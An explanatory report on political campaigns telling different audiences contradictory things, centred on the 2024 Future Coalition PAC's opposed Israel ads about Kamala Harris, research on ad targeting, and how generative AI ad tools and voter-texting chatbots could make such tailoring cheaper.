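# Detecting AI-enabled campaigns that tell different audiences contradictory things

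## What counts as telling different audiences contradictory things?

Contradictory messaging is the practice of making one claim to one group of people and an incompatible claim to another, usually so that neither group sees the other's message. Political campaigns could do this by post and telephone long before the internet. Online advertising made it easier because advertisers can choose who receives each ad, and generative AI (software that produces text, images or video on request) has made it cheap to write a separate message for every group. Detecting the practice requires obtaining messages sent to different people and comparing them, but deciding which pairs count as contradictory is harder than it looks. A case from the 2024 US presidential election is a good place to begin because it has an unusually full public record.

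### The Future Coalition ads

In September 2024 Future Coalition PAC began running YouTube ads in Michigan about Kamala Harris, then vice president and the Democratic candidate for president. The group was a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Its two named officers were Republican operatives, but the ads sounded like praise for Harris. In one script, which CNN (2024) transcribed, the narrator said "She stands with Israel and the Jewish people" and praised her for having put pro-Palestinian protesters "in their place". Other ads focused on her husband, Doug Emhoff, who is Jewish. Michigan has a large Arab American population, much of it angry at the Biden administration's support for Israel's war in Gaza, and the PAC evidently expected the praise to turn these viewers against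 her.

In Pennsylvania, which has a sizeable Jewish population, the same PAC made the opposite case. The Hill's *Super PAC hits Harris with contradictory ads on Israel* reports that a narrator asked why Harris had supported "denying Israel the weapons needed to defeat the Hamas terrorists", why she had shown sympathy for antisemitic college protesters, and why she was running ads "pandering to Palestine". The last question referred to ads about suffering in Gaza that Harris's campaign had just begun running in Michigan. The PAC was using her message to one group of voters against her with another. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk-Funded PAC Chases Jewish and Muslim Votes With Wildly Conflicting Messaging* reproduced a still image from the Pennsylvania campaign that showed Harris's face over a Palestinian flag and the word "two-faced".

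The PAC targeted these ads by ZIP code. 404 Media's *This Is Exactly How an Elon Musk-Funded PAC Is Microtargeting* used Snapchat's published targeting data to show that the PAC sent the pro-Israel version to Michigan ZIP codes with many Muslim voters and the pro-Palestinian version to Pennsylvania ZIP codes with many Jewish voters. Al Jazeera's *How Republican-linked ads stir Israel tensions to undermine Kamala Harris* (2024) reported that Google's data showed the same pattern on YouTube. The Michigan ZIP codes included Dearborn, a Detroit suburb of about 100,000 people with a large Arab American community, and the Pennsylvania ads went to areas including the suburbs of Pittsburgh. The PAC also sent flyers and text messages to thousands of Arab Americans in Michigan.

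Reporters found all this without a leak or special software. CNN came across the Michigan ads in Google's Ads Transparency Center, a public record of ads on Google's services, when the PAC had spent less than $60,000 on them. A few days later the PAC released its Pennsylvania ads, which reporters found in Facebook's ad library. Jewish Insider's *New Republican super PAC airing contradictory ads about Harris’ Israel record* was the first report to connect the two sets, and it includes comments political consultants made about them the day after the Pennsylvania ads came out. It helped a good deal that the PAC had paid for both sets under one name.

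The source of the money emerged only in mid-October, when a filing showed that a non-profit called Building America's Future had provided all of the PAC's funding in a single $3 million donation on 16 August. Non-profits of that type do not have to name their donors. The Wall Street Journal reported that Elon Musk was one of the group's donors. The group's 2024 tax return, which Sludge (2025) obtained, shows that about $74.5 million of the nearly $100 million it raised that year came from one anonymous donor.

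Spending on the ads themselves was modest by American standards. Syracuse University's Institute for Democracy, Journalism & Citizenship's *Final 2024 Report* (2024) counts 44 Facebook and Instagram ads from two linked pages, at an estimated cost of $338,578. The ads were shown to users 20.8 million times. The institute's researchers judged that the ads made virtually the same argument and changed only the group that Harris was said to favour.

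### The terms

A segment is a group of people whom a sender picks out by place, age, interests or other data to send them their own message. Future Coalition's segments were clusters of ZIP codes, which stood in for religion and ethnicity. Interests can also stand in for them. Elissa Slotkin, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, aimed some Facebook ads at users interested in the "Gaza Strip" and the "State of Palestine" and excluded users interested in "Jewish studies", according to a Washington Free Beacon report that Jewish Insider cites.

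Targeting is the sender's choice of which people should receive a message, while tailoring is changing the content to suit them. In *Targeting and/or tailoring*, Gahn and Kruschinski (2026) measured the two separately in all 4,760 ads that six German parties and their leading candidates bought on Facebook and Instagram in the last four weeks of the 2021 election. The parties used both techniques but rarely combined them. The combination matters for contradictory messaging because a party that only targets sends the same text to everyone it picks. If it only tailors, it may publish one ad for pensioners and another for students, but either group can come across both.

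Microtargeting uses data about individuals to target narrow segments and tailor messages to them. Journalists applied the word to the Future Coalition ads, which is a slight stretch, since ZIP codes describe neighbourhoods rather than individuals. Targeting by neighbourhood was still enough to show different audiences different messages.

An ad's delivery is the set of people who were shown it, which can differ from the audience the sender intended because the platform's algorithm also affects who sees what. Jason Roe, a Republican strategist in Michigan, told Jewish Insider that he had himself seen the spots praising Harris for her support of Israel on a streaming service. "They missed the mark on this one," he said. He worried that pro-Israel voters would see the ads and take them at face value. Unintended delivery like this is useful to a detector because it shows a message to people who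 will find it odd.

The sponsor is the person or organisation that pays for a message. An ad identifies its sponsor by name, and the name can mislead. Techdirt's *Don’t Trust The Name On The PAC* (2026) argues that political committees get their influence from their names as well as their money. RBG PAC, a committee in the Syracuse data, named itself after Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the liberal Supreme Court justice. It spent over a million dollars on Facebook and Instagram assuring mostly young women that Donald Trump would not ban abortion nationally. Even an accurate name may lead only to an intermediary. Future Coalition disclosed its donor, as the law requires of super PACs, but that donor did not disclose its own funders.

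An ad archive is a searchable public record of ads that have run on a platform. Examples include the Meta Ad Library, which covers Facebook and Instagram, and Google's Ads Transparency Center. Cross-audience comparison means collecting what one source told different audiences and checking whether the messages are compatible. Where no archive exists, researchers can use data donation, in which volunteers pass on the ads or messages they received.

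A large language model, or LLM, is an AI system trained on text that can write, classify and converse. Nobody has shown that one was used to make the Future Coalition ads. The campaign required only two scripts and two lists of places, which any consultant could have drawn up in an afternoon. The only language model in the Syracuse report is Google's BERT, a small one that the researchers used to sort thousands of ads by topic and tone. AI has plausibly made it cheaper to do the same thing for two hundred segments, but the 2024 case can't support that claim.

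### Four patterns

Two statements contradict each other when they cannot both be true. Inconsistency is the wider class, which takes in statements that could both be true but pull against each other in fact or in values. Reporters use "contradictory" for the whole class, and at least four different things go under the name. (Researchers who compare messages systematically need a finer scale than this one.)

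The mildest case is a difference of emphasis. In the autumn of 2024, Kamala Harris's campaign ran two ads on the Israel-Hamas war. CNN broke the story on 1 November, reporting that the campaign was "amplifying different parts of her message" (quoted in Goddard 2024, *Harris Running Two Ads on Israel and Gaza*). Fox News' *Harris campaign targets different messages about Israel-Hamas war to Jewish, Arab-American voters* quotes both ads. Jewish voters in Pennsylvania saw a clip from her convention speech in which she said "I will always stand up for Israel’s right to defend itself". Arab American voters in Michigan saw her say of Gaza that "We cannot allow ourselves to become numb to the suffering". According to Mediaite's *CNN Calls Out Harris Airing ‘Two Entirely Different Messages’*, the CNN reporter Andrew Kaczynski called these "two entirely different messages" on air and pointed out that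 an editor had cut her remarks about Palestinian suffering from the convention clip.

The two messages are different, but they do not contradict each other. The easiest test is whether one person could say both things together, and Harris did so in public. In a television interview that Al-Monitor (2024) covered, she called the number of innocent Palestinians killed "unconscionable" and in the next sentence affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. It is still fair to complain about the cut, because a Michigan voter might have inferred from the Gaza ad that she would change American policy. HuffPost's *Elon Musk Helped Fund The Most Cynical Super PAC* reports that she in fact supported President Biden's decision to withhold 2,000-pound bombs and planned to continue nearly all other aid without new conditions.

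The definition of contradiction needs care because accusing an opponent of it is itself a campaign tactic. Days before the election, some Pennsylvania voters received anonymous texts, written as if by a Harris supporter, saying her campaign was running "conflicting ads" on Israel because that was what it took to win. The Forward's *Anonymous texts to Pennsylvania voters suggest Harris is duplicitous on Israel* reports The Verge's finding that the sender was a vendor working with a Republican consultant. If a detector had flagged every difference of emphasis as a contradiction, the texts could have cited it as evidence.

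Deliberate vagueness is harder to detect. The sender words a message so loosely that people with opposing views can each read their own views into it. Building America's Future described itself on Facebook as supporting "policies and ideas that make America’s future strong", a phrase few voters of any party would object to. This may be mere boilerplate, since the wording alone does not show intent. Comparing messages across audiences doesn't help either, because every audience gets the same text and only their interpretations conflict.

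Future Coalition belongs to a third kind, opposed claims about the same subject. Most of the individual sentences in its two scripts are compatible. For example, Harris could have hosted Israel's prime minister and also backed holding some bombs back. But the scripts' overall claims contradict each other. Michigan viewers heard that "We can trust she will always support Israel", and Pennsylvanians that she was "campaigning for Palestine and trying to get away with it". The Pennsylvania ad's suggestion that Harris was two-faced doesn't reconcile them, because the Michigan narrator vouched for her support of Israel rather than saying only that she looked pro-Israel. A later batch of ads clashed on a narrower point, how Harris had treated the protesters. Jewish Insider's *Future Coalition PAC continues to air inflammatory ads targeting Harris’ Israel record* (2024) reports that Pennsylvanians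 heard that she sympathised with them and Michiganders that she had stood up to them. It also notes that the PAC carried on after criticism from both parties.

In the remaining pattern, a campaign takes opposed sides under different names. Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns during the 2026 midterms for *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, a report for the investigative group Bellingcat. Think Big sponsored an ad telling viewers in Utah that they could trust a Democratic candidate for Congress because he had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. American Mission sponsored one calling a Republican candidate in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Both sponsors are super PACs, and each had received $20 million from a third, Leading the Future, which opposes regulation that it thinks would constrain AI. Its donors include OpenAI's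 president and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its main opponent, Public First Action, wants AI safety rules and has $40 million from the AI company Anthropic. It also works through one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans.

The ads that Koltai pairs up don't strictly contradict each other, since one man can have fought MAGA in Utah while another fought for it in Texas. But they appeal to opposing values. The same money paid for ads telling one set of voters that opposing Trump's movement is a reason to trust a man, and another set that fighting for it is a recommendation. Leading the Future may well care about neither. Its consistent interest is AI policy, which none of the paired ads mentions. The phrase "AI super PACs" refers to where the money comes from and doesn't mean that AI wrote the ads. A reader who searched the ad archive by sponsor would find nothing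 odd, because each committee's ads are consistent with one another.

### Why checking one message at a time fails

Fact-checkers normally compare a claim with the evidence. One who had seen only the Michigan script would have found that Harris's record supported much of it. Hussein Dabajeh, a Lebanese American consultant in the Detroit area, told Al Jazeera that the ads were "highlighting a record that’s actually true". The PAC also put up billboards in Michigan, and JTA, a Jewish news agency, described their language as "virtually indistinguishable" from what the Harris campaign was telling Jewish voters. A fact-checker who had seen only the Pennsylvania script would have faulted its rhetoric, since withholding one type of bomb is far from denying Israel the means to defeat Hamas. But the script was based on a real decision, which Harris had supported.

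By contrast, Progress 2028, another project that Building America's Future funded, posed as a left-wing policy platform for a Harris presidency. AllSides' *Musk-Backed Republican PACs Publish Misleading "Progress 2028" and Israel Ads* (2024) lists positions in the platform that Harris did not hold, including a ban on fracking. An ordinary fact-check can refute these false attributions one at a time.

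The deception in Future Coalition's ads was mostly in the selection. Harris had a mixed record, and the PAC showed each audience the half it would like least as if it were the whole. The PAC also misled the Michigan audience about who was speaking, by making its ads look like the work of a pro-Harris group. A checker who sees only one ad can't detect either deception without already knowing who paid for it, but both are plain when the scripts are compared. The comparison also doesn't require agreement on the facts. A checker can see that the PAC could not have believed both of its descriptions of Harris without settling what she really thought about Israel. However, the comparison doesn't show which description was wrong, and it requires having both messages.

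Changing position over time is different from telling different audiences contradictory things. Harris favoured a fracking ban when she sought the Democratic nomination in 2019, and had dropped the idea by 2024. Politicians do change their minds, sometimes for good reasons, and she may have been sincere both times. Both statements were also public, and her opponents made sure people saw them. A sender who tells two segments opposite things in the same week can't explain the contradiction as a change of mind, and relies on neither segment hearing the other version.

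Dates therefore count as evidence, and a partial record can get them wrong. AllSides found entries in Google's archive for the pro-Israel ad in the Detroit area from 28 September to 10 October and for the "pandering to Palestine" ad in Pennsylvania from 14 to 21 October. The ads never overlapped in those two entries, so the PAC could have claimed that it changed its position between them. But Jewish Insider had found both versions running in mid-September.

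## How often do campaigns do this?

Nobody has measured how often campaigns tell different audiences contradictory things. Journalists and academics have searched large collections of ads, but most studied who receives political ads or how ad topics vary by group. The Markup's April 2021 article *How Facebook's Ad System Lets Companies Talk Out of Both Sides* came closest to examining contradiction itself.

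The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates technology, examined Facebook ads that volunteers had shared with a New York University project between June 2020 and March 2021, along with Facebook's explanations of why each volunteer was seeing them. It found 18 ads from the oil company ExxonMobil aimed at liberals and 15 aimed at conservatives. Exxon told liberals that it was working on carbon capture, which puts carbon back into the ground, and that it had helped to mass-produce a new design of face mask. It told conservatives that pipelines keep energy affordable and that "The oil and gas industry is THE engine that powers America's economy", and asked them to help resist unnecessary regulation.

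The reporters thought many of these ads implied contradictory attitudes to the urgency of climate change. That is a fair complaint, but an Exxon executive could make all the ads' claims in one speech without contradicting himself, so the ads are inconsistent rather than strictly contradictory. The cable company Comcast is a milder case. It told only liberals that it was helping low-income children get online for school, and only conservatives that it was the "#1 employer of veterans". Both claims can be true, and neither audience seems likely to mind the other's ad.

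The reporters found much less of this in elections. In the mid-2010s many people worried that politicians would use microtargeted ads to make conflicting promises, but few examples had surfaced by 2021. Candidates did raise different subjects with different audiences, such as crime with married women and Social Security (the US state pension) with older voters. Most political advertisers did not address partisans of both sides. Those that did were mainly trade groups and campaigns for ballot propositions, which are proposals that voters decide directly. One of these campaigns, All Voters Vote, wanted Florida to let every voter take part in party primaries, whether or not they had registered with the party. Its ads told liberals that the change would give a say to "every voter" and told conservatives that it would give one to "every American taxpayer", a minor inconsistency, since the two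 groups are not quite the same.

The best evidence that contradictory promises are rare is The Markup's statement that "few examples have surfaced," and it is weak. The statement describes what people had noticed by 2021. The Markup did not sample candidates and count how many had contradicted themselves.

### Who the ads are for

Several academic studies support the view that political advertisers mostly talk to their own side. If so, they have fewer occasions to tell opposing groups opposite things.

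The largest study, *Who Does(n't) Target You?* (Votta, Kruschinski and colleagues, 2023), covers 113 national elections in 95 countries between August 2020 and December 2022. It uses a dataset from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that shows vetted researchers the targeting criteria each political advertiser chose. The study's conference slides give median shares of campaign budgets. About 80% of the money went on ads with at least one targeting criterion, and about 9% on ads that excluded somebody. The researchers counted a criterion only if it narrowed the audience, so an ad for people with one particular interest anywhere in the country has one criterion, and an ad for the same people in certain cities has two. Ads with one criterion took 38% of the budget and ads with two took 22%. Location was the most common type of criterion, at 47%, followed by traits such as age and gender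 at 32%, and interests and online behaviour together at 15%.

The article that followed, *Who Does(n't) Target You?* (2024), puts the total at 2.5 million ads from 54,000 advertisers. Campaigns in richer countries, and in countries with proportional representation, spent more on ads that combined several targeting criteria. Left-wing and right-wing parties used targeting about equally, and each targeted the voters who usually support its side. A later book chapter on the same data, *Who Do Parties Target?*, calls digital targeting a near-universal feature of campaigns.

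All of this measures whom the advertisers chose to reach, not what they told them, and the 2023 slides list content as a subject for future research. The simplicity of the targeting is reassuring about psychological profiling, but it offers little reassurance about contradictory messages, because a sender needs only one criterion to keep two audiences apart, such as the location targeting that the Future Coalition ads relied on.

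American campaigns may differ from the global pattern. Bruns (2025), in *Patterns in Social Media Ad Targeting in the 2024 US Presidential Election*, took notes on a conference talk by Mona Krewel, who had used the same kind of Meta data. She selected about 741,000 ads from some 4,000 party-linked advertisers. Most of the ads were not targeted by age or gender, and their geographic targeting was very broad. The advertisers mainly targeted people by personal interests.

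Two studies looked at whether parties target their own supporters. Stuckelberger and Koedam (2022), in *Parties' voter targeting strategies*, collected 50,671 Facebook ads that 28 parties ran before elections in Austria, Canada, Ireland, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in 2019 and 2020. They compared the people who saw each party's ads with its voters. Parties with more support from women reached more women, and the same pattern held for men, the young and the old. The results for regions were mixed. Facebook's public archive, the source of the data, records who saw an ad but not whom the party targeted, so Facebook's algorithm could have caused some of the match.

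*Preaching to the choirs* (Hove, Hobolt and colleagues, 2026) found that Danish parties concentrated on their existing voters in the 2022 general election. The researchers chose that election because it was a hard case for the idea that campaigns do this. Most earlier research came from the United States, where turnout is low and party loyalty strong, so campaigns gain by getting existing supporters to the polls. Denmark has many parties, high turnout and weak loyalties, so one would expect its parties to go after new voters. Hove's Danish essay on voter targeting, *Hvem målretter dig, og virker det?*, reports that the areas parties targeted had given them on average 2.1 percentage points more of the vote at the previous election than the country as a whole, a large gap when most parties get less than 10%.

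So a party that courts its own voters is unlikely to promise open borders to some of them and closed borders to others. But its voters are not all alike, and the Danish study also found that parties adjusted their messages to what they presumed each group wanted. Hove's essay gives the example of a party that tells young people it will speed up the climate transition and tells older people that this won't raise the price of petrol, meat sauce or the summer trip to Mallorca. Both groups could be loyal supporters, and Hove asks which message reflects the party's real priorities. He raises this as a worry, and neither his essay nor the Danish study reports an actual case.

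### What the ads say to each group

Danish parties did advertise different subjects to different groups. They aimed ads about health and inflation at older people two to three times as often as at young people, and ads about education at the young about three times as often as at the old. They also ran more ads about inflation and energy in areas where energy prices had risen sharply in 2022. A University of Amsterdam article on Hove's doctoral research, *Political microtargeting deepens social divides and AI is making it easier* (2025), explains why he still thinks this matters. Voters who see only their own age group's issues may come to believe that a party cares about nothing else. In his words, the groups then drift apart "not because policies actually differ, but because messaging is selectively delivered". His dissertation, *The nature and consequences of online political microtargeting*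 (2025), argues that legislators and researchers should think less about microtargeting as a "manipulation machine" and more about how it divides people. That may be right, but division is a different harm from contradiction, since a party can stress different subjects to different groups without contradicting itself.

Ads in France followed the same pattern. *On Detecting Policy-Related Political Ads* (Sosnovik, Kessi and colleagues, 2023) covers about 77,000 French-language ads collected from Meta's archive in the first half of 2022, a period that included the presidential election. The researchers trained software to sort the ads into 14 policy areas. Women saw a disproportionate number of ads about health, people under 25 saw more about law and crime, and people over 55 saw more about immigration. On a 0-to-1 scale that penalizes both missed ads and wrongly included ones, the best version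 of the software scored 0.60 overall, with scores ranging from 0.19 for social policy to 0.78 for the environment. Three paid annotators could not agree on any category for 16% of the ads they labelled. Even perfect topic labels would not reveal contradictions, because an ad calling for more immigration and one calling for less would both be labelled "Immigration".

Referendums look like a better place to search, because a referendum ad usually takes a side. The Swiss vote on national questions about four times a year. For *The Direct Democracy Paradox*, Capozzi (2025) gathered about 40,000 Meta ads that ran in Switzerland between January 2021 and September 2025. He used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether each ad concerned a referendum and whether it favoured Yes or No. He checked 100 of its answers by hand, and all were right.

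One could use labels like these to look for a sponsor that urged Yes on one audience and No on another. Capozzi instead studied whether advertising was associated with results. He added up the ad views on each side and found that proposals with relatively more Yes advertising tended to pass, with a moderate correlation of 0.39. He cautions that this may be because popular proposals attract more money.

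His other analysis covered the 2023 federal election. The nationalist Swiss People's Party reached an audience that leaned towards men, and the Greens one that leaned towards women and the young. The parties also focused on different subjects. The People's Party had immigration and national security to itself, while the Social Democrats and Greens accounted for most of the advertising on climate and pensions. Capozzi calls this "talking past each other". The analysis compares parties with one another, but finding contradictory messaging would require comparing what the same party told different audiences. He also notes that Meta's data cannot be used to separate the effects of the advertiser's targeting from those of the algorithm's delivery.

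The most ambitious comparison of audiences within one election is an undergraduate thesis, *A Case for Regulating Political Microtargeting* (Davis, 2025). It covers 120,712 Meta ads that ran between 1 September and 5 November 2024, the last two months of the US presidential race. Trump's page bought 17,235 of them, Harris's page bought 51,988, and other advertisers who named either candidate, including parties, unions and super PACs, bought the remaining 51,489. Davis used GPT-4o to label each ad's caption with one of 15 themes, one of five emotional tones, and a stance on each candidate. Davis then calculated each label's share of impressions (the number of times an ad appeared on a screen) by state, age and gender.

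The labels differed widely between other states and swing states, the competitive ones that decide presidential elections. GPT-4o labelled the captions fearful for 13.4% of the Trump campaign's impressions in swing states and 3.2% in other states. For the Harris campaign, the figures were 17.5% and 4.6%. Among the outside advertisers, the economy was the theme of 32.5% of impressions in swing states and 3.5% elsewhere.

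The figures for age are more dramatic and harder to believe. According to them, fearful captions made up 97% of the Trump campaign's impressions among people aged 45 to 64. That group received about 40% of the campaign's impressions, so fearful captions should account for at least 39% of the total. But in the breakdown by state, they account for 13.4% in one kind of state and 3.2% in the other. Both breakdowns describe the same ads, so at least one of them must be wrong. A smaller weakness is that Davis checked only 30 of the model's labels by hand, though all 30 matched her own. Meta also had no audience data for 13% of the ads, and for 23% of Trump's. The captions leave out words inside images and videos, which carry much of an ad's message.

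Her figures also don't show what the campaigns intended. She describes ads as "targeted" at young people or women, but the public archive records who was shown each ad, and Krewel found that most party-linked ads in the same election set no target for age or gender. Much of the difference in audiences may have come from Meta's algorithm. If so, a campaign could have published one set of ads to everybody and still appeared in this analysis to tailor its tone to each age group.

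Davis opens the thesis with two Future Coalition ads that were running on Meta in the same week of September, but her method could not have found them. It pools the impressions of all outside advertisers into support and opposition, so a PAC that praised Harris in Michigan and attacked her in Pennsylvania would look the same as two PACs that disagreed. Davis suggests that later work search for conflicting messages that the same advertiser sent to different demographic groups, but none of these studies has done so.

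### Why there is no rate

The rate at which campaigns tell different audiences contradictory things is unknown, because the only evidence so far is a list of anecdotal cases. Calculating a rate would also require the number of campaigns examined in the same way and an estimate of how many cases that examination would have missed.

The anecdotes come from searches that started with something suspicious. Exxon stood out because it had bought ads for both liberals and conservatives, and reporters connected Future Coalition's two sets of ads because both were paid for under the same name. Such cases prove that the practice exists and show what it looks like, but they can't show how common it is because the searches didn't cover a representative sample of campaigns.

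It would be better to draw sponsors at random, collect everything each one told its different segments, and compare the messages. If 1% of sponsors contradicted themselves, a random sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them, so finding none would be decent evidence that the true rate was below 1%. This works only if the researcher can see all the messages and recognise a contradiction.

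Nobody can currently see all the messages. *Facebook Political Ads And Accountability* (2020) cites an audit that found more than 100,000 ads with political content missing from Facebook's library. Nearly all of them came from advertisers that had not registered with the Federal Election Commission, which regulates US campaign finance. Because these were obscure advertisers, who have the least reputation to lose, researchers can't allow for the missing ads as they could if the gaps were random. Even Exxon's ads were mostly outside the political category, so Facebook published no spending figures for those. When The Markup asked about the ads in its story, which came from several companies, Facebook removed some for lacking the required political label but would not say which. All the academic studies described here also cover only Meta's platforms, so a campaign that made one promise in a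 Facebook ad and the opposite one by text message would look consistent in every study.

The answer also depends on what is counted. If any difference in theme or tone counts, nearly every campaign that can afford targeting does this, and the Danish, French and American figures could all be cited as proof. If only statements that cannot both be true count, searches so far have found a handful of cases. Headlines about microtargeting often combine the high number from the loose definition with alarm about the strict one. Davis's results could be misread this way. They show that older people saw a different mix of ads from younger people, and they would look much the same whether or not any sponsor had contradicted itself.

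### Restraint and concealment

There is reason to think the true rate is low. Bridget Barrett, then a doctoral student in political communication at the University of North Carolina, told The Markup that most companies don't split their messages by politics because "Good, consistent branding is hard enough to do for one audience". The point also applies to candidates, who campaign under one name and can be asked about anything in debates and interviews. A second, incompatible version of the campaign would need its own scripts and testing, and staff would have to remember which audience had heard what. The German parties that Gahn and Kruschinski studied rarely combined targeting with tailoring, even when the messages didn't contradict each other. There is also evidence that parties mostly address their own voters, so it would be surprising if many candidates were running two opposed campaigns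 at once.

The reply is that hidden cases go uncounted. If a sender keeps two audiences properly apart, nobody is in a position to complain, so there would be no known examples whether campaigns refrained from doing this or hid it well. This reply is weak on its own because it is consistent with any rate. It is stronger when it comes with an account of where the hidden cases are likely to be.

Barrett's argument applies to senders with a brand to protect. A super PAC that is registered in the summer and abandoned in November is unknown to voters and has no brand, so it can say whatever suits each district. A donor who funds several committees with different names, like those behind the 2026 super PAC networks, can send contradictory messages while each committee stays consistent. The Markup's findings fit this, since the few political advertisers it found talking to both sides were trade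 groups and ballot campaigns, which nobody votes for by name. Outside advertisers were also a large presence in Davis's collection, where they bought 43% of the ads and got 46% of the impressions.

On present evidence, the argument that campaigns hold back from contradicting themselves is convincing for candidates and established parties, at least in the ads they publish on the big platforms. Contradictory promises are probably rare in those ads. There is no good reason to assume the same of outside groups, and there is no count of how often they make such promises.

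The argument could also weaken with time. Keeping up a brand for two audiences is hard partly because it means writing and testing twice as much material, and software has started to do that kind of work cheaply. It is also hard because somebody might put the two versions side by side, a risk that depends on how many people are looking.

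## What has generative AI changed?

Generative AI can now write, voice and edit a second version of a campaign in minutes, but there seems to be no confirmed case of a candidate, party or political committee using it to write contradictory claims and send them to different segments. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because reporters found the known cases of contradictory messaging by happening to compare ads, and someone with two conflicting scripts usually can't tell whether a consultant or a language model wrote them. Reporters have documented campaigns adopting tools that would make the practice easy. Covert operators have gone further, using AI to speak through invented people who disagree with one another.

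### Writing more versions

Writing the scripts now costs almost nothing. A 30-second script is about 75 words, so scripts for 200 audience segments total 15,000 words, or roughly 20,000 tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies charge). At $25 per million tokens, a plausible price for a strong model, they would cost 50 cents. If the model drafted and revised at length before answering, it might use ten times as many tokens and cost $5. A copywriter who spent 20 minutes on each script would need about 67 hours.

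Political firms already sell this kind of output. According to Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics*, Push Digital Group, which works for Republicans, uses AI to make hundreds of ad variants automatically. Two progressive startups, Chorus AI and BattlegroundAI, offer tools that generate social media ads. In a 2026 survey by the American trade association for political consultants, 83% of political professionals said they used AI tools for work at least weekly, up from 59% a year earlier, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

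Hundreds of variants don't necessarily make hundreds of different claims. Advertisers made variants long before AI to test which picture or opening line gets the most clicks, and most automated variants probably serve the same purpose. But larger numbers make contradictions harder to rule out. Two hundred scripts make 19,900 pairs, and a campaign would have to compare every pair to be sure that no script contradicted another. A language model could do this too, but a campaign that skips the check could contradict itself unintentionally.

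The best figures on AI in American campaigns concern video ads. By May 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads in the midterms that sponsors had made or altered with AI, and about $20 million in spending on them. By early September it had listed 164 ads and just under $80 million in spending, according to its report *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Greenwood reports that by mid-October the list had grown to 220 ads in 34 states and more than $137 million. After the election, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put total spending at $187 million. The project had identified less than $50,000 in 2024.

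In the October count, only 27% of these ads carried a disclaimer that AI was involved. In the September release, undisclosed ads made up 69% of the ads and 78% of the spending, so sponsors spent more on the average undisclosed ad than on the average disclosed one. Republican advertisers paid for 81% of the ads in the October count and Democrats for 12%. Deck's figure for Republican-affiliated groups after the election is 90%.

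The $187 million is an estimate of what sponsors paid to show the ads, and it doesn't measure how far AI has spread the kind of tailoring that contradictory messaging needs. In October it came to over $600,000 for each ad on the list. A sponsor who spends that much on one video wants a large audience to see it. Two hundred cheap versions for two hundred segments would appear in the data as many ads with little spent on each.

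The project's method is also better at finding AI-generated images than AI-written text. Its researchers searched for disclaimers, followed news reports, took leads from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact, and watched for images that looked synthetic. None of this would reveal that a language model wrote a script that an actor then read to a camera. The researchers say they are undercounting. The text they miss is the important part for contradictory messaging, since the contradiction is usually in the words.

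The best-known AI ads of 2026 deceived in another way, by falsely attributing words or actions to an opponent. In Texas, the Republican Senate candidate Ken Paxton ran an ad in which an AI-generated copy of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, talks about God and biological sex. Talarico had spoken about these subjects, but Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* reports that the ad altered some of his wording and took some of it out of context. Earlier in the year, according to Deseret News, Paxton had run an AI ad showing the sitting senator, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democrat, and Cornyn replied with an AI video of Paxton driving with his alleged mistresses. Of these two ads, only Paxton's disclosed the use of AI, in small print.

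Ads like these can mislead, but a fact-checker needs only one copy and the public record to show how. The ads also suggest that campaigns have become less embarrassed about using AI. A November 2025 study cited by PolitiFact found that campaigns were wary of AI because they expected the press and the public to react badly. PolitiFact sees signs that this attitude is changing. Fear of embarrassment was one reason campaigns held back from sending AI-written messages of any kind, including contradictory ones.

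### Ad tools that choose the version

A person still decides who gets which of the agencies' variants, but the platforms' own tools leave that decision to software. In Google's responsive search ads, which date from 2018, the advertiser enters up to 15 headlines and 4 descriptions. For each search, Google's system shows up to three headlines and two descriptions, picking the combination it predicts will do best. A full set allows 32,760 different ads, counting the order of the parts. Meta's dynamic creative mixes up to ten pictures or videos with up to five variants each of the main text, headline, description and button, which allows up to 6,250 combinations.

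Generative AI can produce more of the parts of an ad. By 2025 Meta's Advantage+ tools could reword an advertiser's text and create new backgrounds for its pictures, and Google's tools could write headlines from the advertiser's website. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta wanted to automate the whole process by the end of 2026. A business would supply a picture of its product and a budget, and the software would make the ad, find the audience and vary the ad by viewer. One person might see a car climbing a snowy mountain while another sees the same car on a city street.

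Political advertisers have had less access to generative ad tools than shops have. In November 2023 Meta barred them from using its own, but campaigns could still write variants with another company's software and upload them as ordinary ads.

A tool that only recombines an advertiser's material can't produce a claim the advertiser didn't supply, but it can show different supplied claims to different audiences. Suppose a PAC had loaded "she will always support Israel" and "she is campaigning for Palestine" into one ad as alternative headlines. The software would have learned from clicks which headline worked in Dearborn and which in the Pittsburgh suburbs, and would have delivered them accordingly without a list of ZIP codes or any other targeting by the PAC.

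Software that writes new text to get more clicks from each kind of viewer will favour whatever works with that viewer, even if it contradicts what another viewer saw, since the contradiction doesn't lower the click rate. This follows from how the tools work, but there is no documented example from an election. Product sellers have little reason to worry, since few people mind that an ad showed someone else the same car on a different road. A candidate, however, would have to explain why their tax policy varied by viewer.

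### Chatbots that text voters

A chatbot writes its message during the conversation, whereas every version of an ad is finished before voters see it. In late 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in southern Pennsylvania, used a chatbot named Ashley to phone voters. It could speak more than 20 languages. Some people had long conversations with it, but iNFOnews reports that many gave one-word answers, as they might to a bank's automated phone line.

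By 2026 the business had moved to text messages. The best-documented product is Convos, which launched in 2025 as PubSent. According to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, a campaign supplies candidate biographies, policies, platforms and event details, which Convos uses to prepare an AI agent that sends short "starter texts". The company encourages clients to disclose the AI in that first text, and the system stops when a recipient asks.

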